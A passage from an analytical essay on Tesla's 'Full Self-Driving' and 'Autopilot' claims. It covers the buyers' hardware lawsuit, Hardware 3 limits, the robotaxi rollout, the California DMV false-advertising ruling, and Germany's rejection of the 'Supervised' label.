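The later sales are harder to defend. Musk's offer of a free computer in 2019 implied that the original one fell short. Yet Tesla kept the hardware claim on its Autopilot page until August 2024, by which time it had sold millions of cars with Hardware 3. On a call about 2024 earnings, Musk said Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers too, and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package". Each failed generation gave Tesla more reason to qualify the claim, though this doesn't prove that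 the company knew Hardware 3 would fail while it was selling cars with it.

### Tesla's defence

In November 2022, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the buyers' case, arguing that failing to reach a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud. In general that must be right, or every company that missed an ambitious target would be guilty of fraud. Tesla had also published its caveats, kept developing the software, and told drivers in its manuals and contracts that the current features provided only assistance.

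Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has distinguished between what FSD does and what it is meant to become, which helps Tesla's case. In late 2020, Tesla's lawyers wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that FSD was a Level 2 system and did not make the cars autonomous. Under Smith's distinction, Tesla could say this and still sell "Full Self-Driving" without contradicting itself, because the name described the goal rather than the software as it was then.

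But Tesla's lawyers also told the DMV that even the final release of the city-street feature, the main thing FSD buyers were waiting for, would be Level 2. Tesla may have planned to reach autonomy with some later software, but customers could not have learned that from the order page.

Lin also found that Tesla's caveat about releasing the software only after regulatory approval did not correct its claim that the car had the right hardware, because a buyer could believe both. The buyers had evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California. Lin thought a jury could consider whether the caveat had "lulled" people into blaming regulators for a delay with technical causes.

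Smith has since argued that "self-driving" has a settled meaning. If it means that a car needs no human driver, the name was wrong on the day of sale. Tesla's hope of building such a car could excuse a missed deadline, but it didn't make the name accurate in the meantime. This is a better argument against the name than against Musk's honesty, since he could have sincerely expected the cars to drive themselves eventually.

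### The buyers' class action

The court let the fraud claims proceed only on the hardware statement and Musk's prediction of a cross-country drive, so the lawsuit is not about the name. In August 2025, Judge Lin allowed certain California buyers to sue together over the hardware statement. She did not allow this for the prediction, because Musk had made it only four times and nothing showed that most buyers had seen it.

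Tesla replied that most buyers might not have seen the hardware statement either. In December 2019, more than 11 million people visited its website, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin found this unpersuasive because most visitors weren't buying FSD, and anyone about to spend thousands of dollars on it would probably read the description.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out her order on 16 October 2026. The three judges held that the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

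If the buyers lose, few of them are likely to sue alone, because a lawyer would cost more than the few thousand dollars at stake. Tesla could then avoid paying most of them without a court ever deciding whether it misled them. They all saw the words "Full Self-Driving", but their case doesn't rest on those words.

### Which cars can still become self-driving?

In October 2025, Musk told investors that a software update would make millions of existing Teslas fully self-driving, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet. Six months later, he admitted that millions of them cannot drive without supervision, as Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported. Those cars have Hardware 3, which Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023.

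| Hardware | Installed in new cars | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original FSD hardware | From October 2016 | Supervised; Musk promised FSD buyers a free Hardware 3 computer |
| Hardware 3 | Early 2019 to early 2023 | Supervised; Musk says it cannot run unsupervised FSD |
| Hardware 4 | From 2023 | Supervised in customers' cars; Tesla promises unsupervised FSD in 2027 |

Musk blames memory bandwidth, the speed at which the computer can move data between its memory and its processor. Hardware 3 has an eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, reported Musk's explanation that Hardware 3 should have had a third, but a controller fault reduced it. If so, part of the shortfall was an engineering mistake rather than a limit that Tesla knew about when it sold the cars.

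In April 2026, Tesla offered these owners either a discounted trade-in or a retrofit with a new computer and cameras. Lambert reported that the company then skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrades on its October earnings call. At the annual meeting on 3 December, an owner asked whether buyers could move FSD to a new car and get a discount. Musk said yes but gave no terms, according to *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD*, from the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (Hale, 2026) pointed out that Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March. Schock considers the retrofit all but abandoned, though 快科技 reports only that there was no news of it at the meeting.

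A transfer would still require the owner to buy another Tesla, and the new car would not yet drive itself either. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November, requires constant supervision. The company aims to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027.

Niedermeyer was therefore right about the cars Tesla sold in 2016. Tesla has not made them drive unsupervised anywhere, even with a newer computer.

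### What the robotaxis can do

His broader claim, that Tesla's whole approach was a fantasy, has held up less well. Tesla now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, using cameras without the laser sensors that his sources in 2016 considered necessary. After starting its robotaxi service in Austin, the company began unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). On 3 September it put the Cybercab, a two-door car without a steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. The Cybercab has since entered service in Dallas, and Tesla plans to launch it in Miami on 10 December.

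Tesla's robotaxi mileage has grown quickly. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles as of late July, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By 3 September the total had passed one million, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company didn't say whether this included supervised driving, and that Waymo had passed 200 million.

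Going from one million to 10 million miles in 90 days would take 1,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day. A busy taxi can drive that far, and federal regulators estimate the fleet at about 1,000 cars, so the figure is plausible. But it may combine miles driven with and without a supervisor, and only the miles without one are evidence of whether the cars can drive themselves.

There is still little safety data. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes crashes in the Cybercab's first two months of service. Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board. Without the Cybercab's own mileage, it is hard to compare its eight crashes with a human driver's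 record.

NHTSA has two inquiries open and has not found Tesla at fault in either. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how Tesla certified that a car without ordinary controls meets federal safety standards. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate a complaint about speeding. It has four reports of such speeding so far, none involving a crash.

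People also help the cars from a distance. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) counted five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and questioned whether the cars are Level 4. Remote help doesn't rule out Level 4, as long as the car can reach a safe stop without it.

Tesla got this far partly by confining its robotaxis to selected parts of a few cities, as Niedermeyer said serious companies do. Musk once dismissed self-driving that depends on maps as brittle. But Tesla is now building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking, according to *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026). Niedermeyer was wrong if he meant that cameras could never support a driverless service. He may still be right about a car that drives itself everywhere, which is what Musk promised in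 2016.

The robotaxis that NHTSA is examining are Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year, so their success does not help someone who bought a Model S ten years earlier. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Tesla wants the first customer-owned Model Ys to join its robotaxi service in the second quarter of 2027, but has not explained what owners would earn or who would insure the cars.

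## Did regulators agree that the names mislead?

In October 2016, Niedermeyer noted that California was considering a ban on terms like Tesla's. Nine years later, the state ruled that the two names mislead, but it relied on its general advertising law rather than a ban on specific terms.

### How the case began

The California DMV licenses car makers and dealers, and can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. In May 2018 two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), asked it to investigate Tesla. They pointed out that Teslas did not meet the definition of an autonomous car in the DMV's new rules for driverless vehicles. In a second letter (2019), they argued, much as Niedermeyer does, that people Tesla had misled were likely to use Autopilot differently.

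The DMV opened an investigation in 2021. While the case was under way, the legislature passed a law against making buyers think a car is more autonomous than it is. The law was similar to the ban Niedermeyer had mentioned, but the DMV based its case on broader laws.

### What the DMV charged

In July 2022 the California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's two California licences, for making and selling cars. Its *Accusation* (2022) against the dealer licence covers marketing that Tesla published, mainly on its website, between May 2021 and July 2022. The DMV objected to the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It also objected to a longer passage about a car that checks its owner's calendar if the owner says nothing, drives to the next appointment and parks itself.

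The state's Vehicle Code prohibits dealers from making untrue or misleading statements in their advertising. The DMV had to prove that Tesla had made such statements. It did not allege that they had caused a crash or that Tesla had set out to deceive anyone.

The DMV argued that the names were more than brands, because they told buyers that the cars would drive themselves. Tesla's disclaimer said that the current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV argued that a disclaimer that contradicts the product's name is itself misleading and does not cure the violation.

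The DMV's later press releases date the accusations to November 2023, apparently because it filed an amended version then.

### Tesla's defence

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued in December 2023 that the DMV was violating the company's right to free speech. It also argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and that Tesla had taken the department's silence as "implicit approval".

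The complaint about the DMV's delay is fair. If the names were dangerous, the department let Tesla use them for years while hundreds of thousands of people bought the cars. But its silence didn't make the names more accurate. The free-speech argument also depends on whether the names mislead, because American courts generally give misleading advertising no constitutional protection.

In June 2024, Tesla asked administrative law judge Juliet Cox to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla also argued that its many disclosures prevented the names from misleading anyone, and that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. Cox refused to dismiss the case, agreeing with the DMV's lawyer that the department should first have a chance to present its evidence. The DMV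 presented its evidence at a five-day hearing in Oakland in July 2025.

### Judge Cox's decision

An administrative law judge hears evidence from both sides, but the proceeding is less formal than a trial (Transport Topics, *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*). Cox's decision was only a proposal, which the DMV could accept or change. She issued it on 20 November 2025, and it became public on 16 December (Mui and Nieves, 2025, *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*).

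Cox considered Tesla's marketing together with surveys of people who had seen it. She treated the two names differently, and Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* explains her reasoning in detail.

Cox found that a reasonable person could take "Autopilot" to mean that the car does not need the driver's constant attention. She did not find the name plainly false, and Tesla's comparison with aircraft does give it an accurate meaning. But she placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity deliberately, so they can mislead customers and later deny it.

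She called "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. That defence was awkward because customers had paid Tesla thousands of dollars expecting their cars to drive themselves.

Tesla also argued that the sentence about trips with no action from the driver described its plans. Cox rejected this because Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense. She noted that the marketing had suggested only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy.

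The survey evidence was less one-sided than her language. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that, by the figures of Tesla's own polling expert, about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Tesla could say that most buyers were not confused, but a third is a lot of drivers when the mistake concerns whether they need to watch the road. It is also close to the share of wrong answers in the British survey of such names.

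Cox ruled against Tesla despite its disclaimers. The disclaimers show that Tesla did not hide the need for supervision, and a careful buyer would have learned of it. They are less help to someone who sees only the name, or who reads the name and the disclaimers and concludes that the warning is a formality that will soon disappear.

Cox proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla, whose Fremont factory employs about 20,000 people and builds around half a million cars a year, called this "draconian". Cox answered that without such a threat there was no reason to think Tesla would stop. She declined to order refunds because the case had not established how much money buyers had lost.

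### Sixty days to comply

The DMV accepted Cox's findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the agency would permanently set aside the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence. The agency gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot", after which it would suspend Tesla's dealer licence for 30 days.

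Tesla had 60 days, according to the DMV's own release, which put the deadline at 14 February 2026. Some news reports gave a longer period. Hot Air's *California judge threatens to shut down Tesla sales and production* (2025), for example, reported 90 days.

Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January. The California DMV confirmed on 17 February, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla no longer used the word in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

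Tesla kept the words "Full Self-Driving." It had already replaced "Capability" with "(Supervised)" in 2024, after the DMV brought its case, and the department accepted this as a sufficient correction. As a result, Tesla gave up "Autopilot," which Cox had found only ambiguous, but kept most of "Full Self-Driving Capability," which she had found false.

The new label is an improvement because it puts the driver's duty in the name, where a buyer is more likely to see it than in a note further down the page. But the DMV's 2022 objection to Tesla's disclaimers could also be made to the new label, since a car that needs supervision is not fully self-driving. In the British survey, adding "(Supervised)" barely changed what people believed about the driver's legal responsibility. Cox thought it would be no burden for Tesla to change its marketing further to make clear that the cars do not drive themselves,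 but the DMV did not require this.

### Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV

Tesla complied with the ruling but has challenged it in court. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, saying the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

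Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never proved that actual Californian buyers were confused. It says nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings that the car is not autonomous, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla also repeats its complaint that the DMV knew about the names for years. The DMV has said it will defend the decision. By early December 2026 there was no report of a ruling.

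The lawsuit could matter even though Tesla has already changed its marketing. The DMV brought the accusations and made the final decision on them, so the Superior Court would be the first body outside that process to examine the findings. Tesla also has a practical reason to want them overturned because, as Electrek points out, people suing the company over Autopilot crashes can use a formal finding of false advertising as evidence. A federal judge had just upheld the award in the Key Largo case, and Tesla had settled at least four other crash lawsuits since that verdict.

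### Germany rejects the label that California accepted

Germany's transport ministry was stricter than the DMV about the same product. On 6 October 2026 it wrote that the name "FSD – Full Self-Driving Supervised" was misleading, even with the word "Supervised" in it, because the system does not take over the whole task of driving.

By then, Tesla had offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". Hesse (2026) reported in *Teslas Fahrassistent* that Musk discussed the system with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, on 9 September, and that the conversation became public only when the ministry answered a parliamentary question.

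In return, the ministry could help Tesla get the official approval that a car maker needs before it can sell such a system in Europe. In the United States, a car maker certifies its own cars. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) described the new name as a way to help secure that European approval. Germany now supports approval across the European Union. Lambert reported that the two sides also agreed that the system may exceed the speed limit by up to 10 percent, compared with up to 50 percent in the version that the Dutch authorities approved.

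The new name is accurate for a Level 2 system, but Tesla changed little else. Lambert found that Tesla's German page was a translation of the American one with the product name replaced. It still said that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous". In Europe, Tesla has now met Niedermeyer's 2016 demand as it applies to the name, but not to the rest of its marketing.

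### May a taxi with a driver be a "robotaxi"?

Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) reported that California's utilities commission, which also regulates ride-hailing, was asking whether ride services that use Level 2 cars should follow the same rules as driverless ones. Waymo proposed barring the Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Waymo competes with Tesla, so it would benefit from the restriction.

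Tesla replied on 13 February 2026 that its cars in the service were Level 2, needed a licensed driver at the wheel, and so fell outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. But it opposed the ban on the three terms. The blogger DSHR (2026), in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service*, calls this having it both ways. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that, a month after Tesla's reply, a commission official said Tesla was not running an autonomous service in the state.

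Tesla called Waymo's proposal "wholly unnecessary" because California's advertising laws already cover misleading marketing. Tesla's complaint against the DMV, which had just applied those laws to Tesla's marketing, is dated the same day. The two positions are compatible if Tesla thinks the laws are good and the DMV misapplied them. But if Tesla wins its lawsuit by showing that the DMV needed proof of actual confusion, the existing laws will be harder to enforce, and Waymo will have a better argument for a specific ban.

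The safety argument against "robotaxi" is weaker than the one against "Full Self-Driving". A passenger who wrongly believes the car is driving itself does not have to take over, and the driver Tesla puts at the wheel knows what the job is. The word is also accurate for Tesla's cars in Texas that have nobody in the driver's seat. In California, the main harm is that customers may not know what they are paying for.

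On 4 September, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) sent the parties a proposed decision by Commissioner Matthew Baker. It has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it, which could happen on 8 October at the earliest.

### How far the ruling supports Niedermeyer

California and Germany support Niedermeyer's mildest claim, that Tesla's names overstate what the systems do. Cox also came close to his idea of the expectation gap when she asked how attentive a reasonable person would believe a driver must be.

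The judge's ruling does not establish that the names caused crashes, because the DMV did not allege this and did not need to. It does not establish fraud either. She came closest when she remarked on deliberate ambiguity, but that remark was about "Autopilot", while Niedermeyer's charge of fraud is about Full Self-Driving. The case also covered marketing from 2021 and 2022, so it did not decide what Tesla knew when it began selling Full Self-Driving in 2016.

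Niedermeyer expected regulators to go much further. In his March 2019 article for The Drive, he called Full Self-Driving unsafe at any price and predicted that regulators would probably take it off the market. He based this on NHTSA guidance that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not account for foreseeable inattention. He wrote that NHTSA would have "little choice but to act" if crash investigators found that better safeguards could have prevented more deaths.

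NHTSA did act, but it left Autopilot on sale. Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) refers to years of federal investigations and recalls. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars and added more warnings through a software update after NHTSA questioned whether Autopilot did enough to prevent misuse. Niedermeyer was right that the regulator would treat inattention as a fault in the car's design as well as in the driver. But he assumed in 2019 that a proper fix would mean refitting every car at ruinous cost, and he underestimated how easily Tesla could respond with new software.

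In October 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation of 2.88 million Teslas. The agency had linked FSD to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and was examining cases in which cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes.
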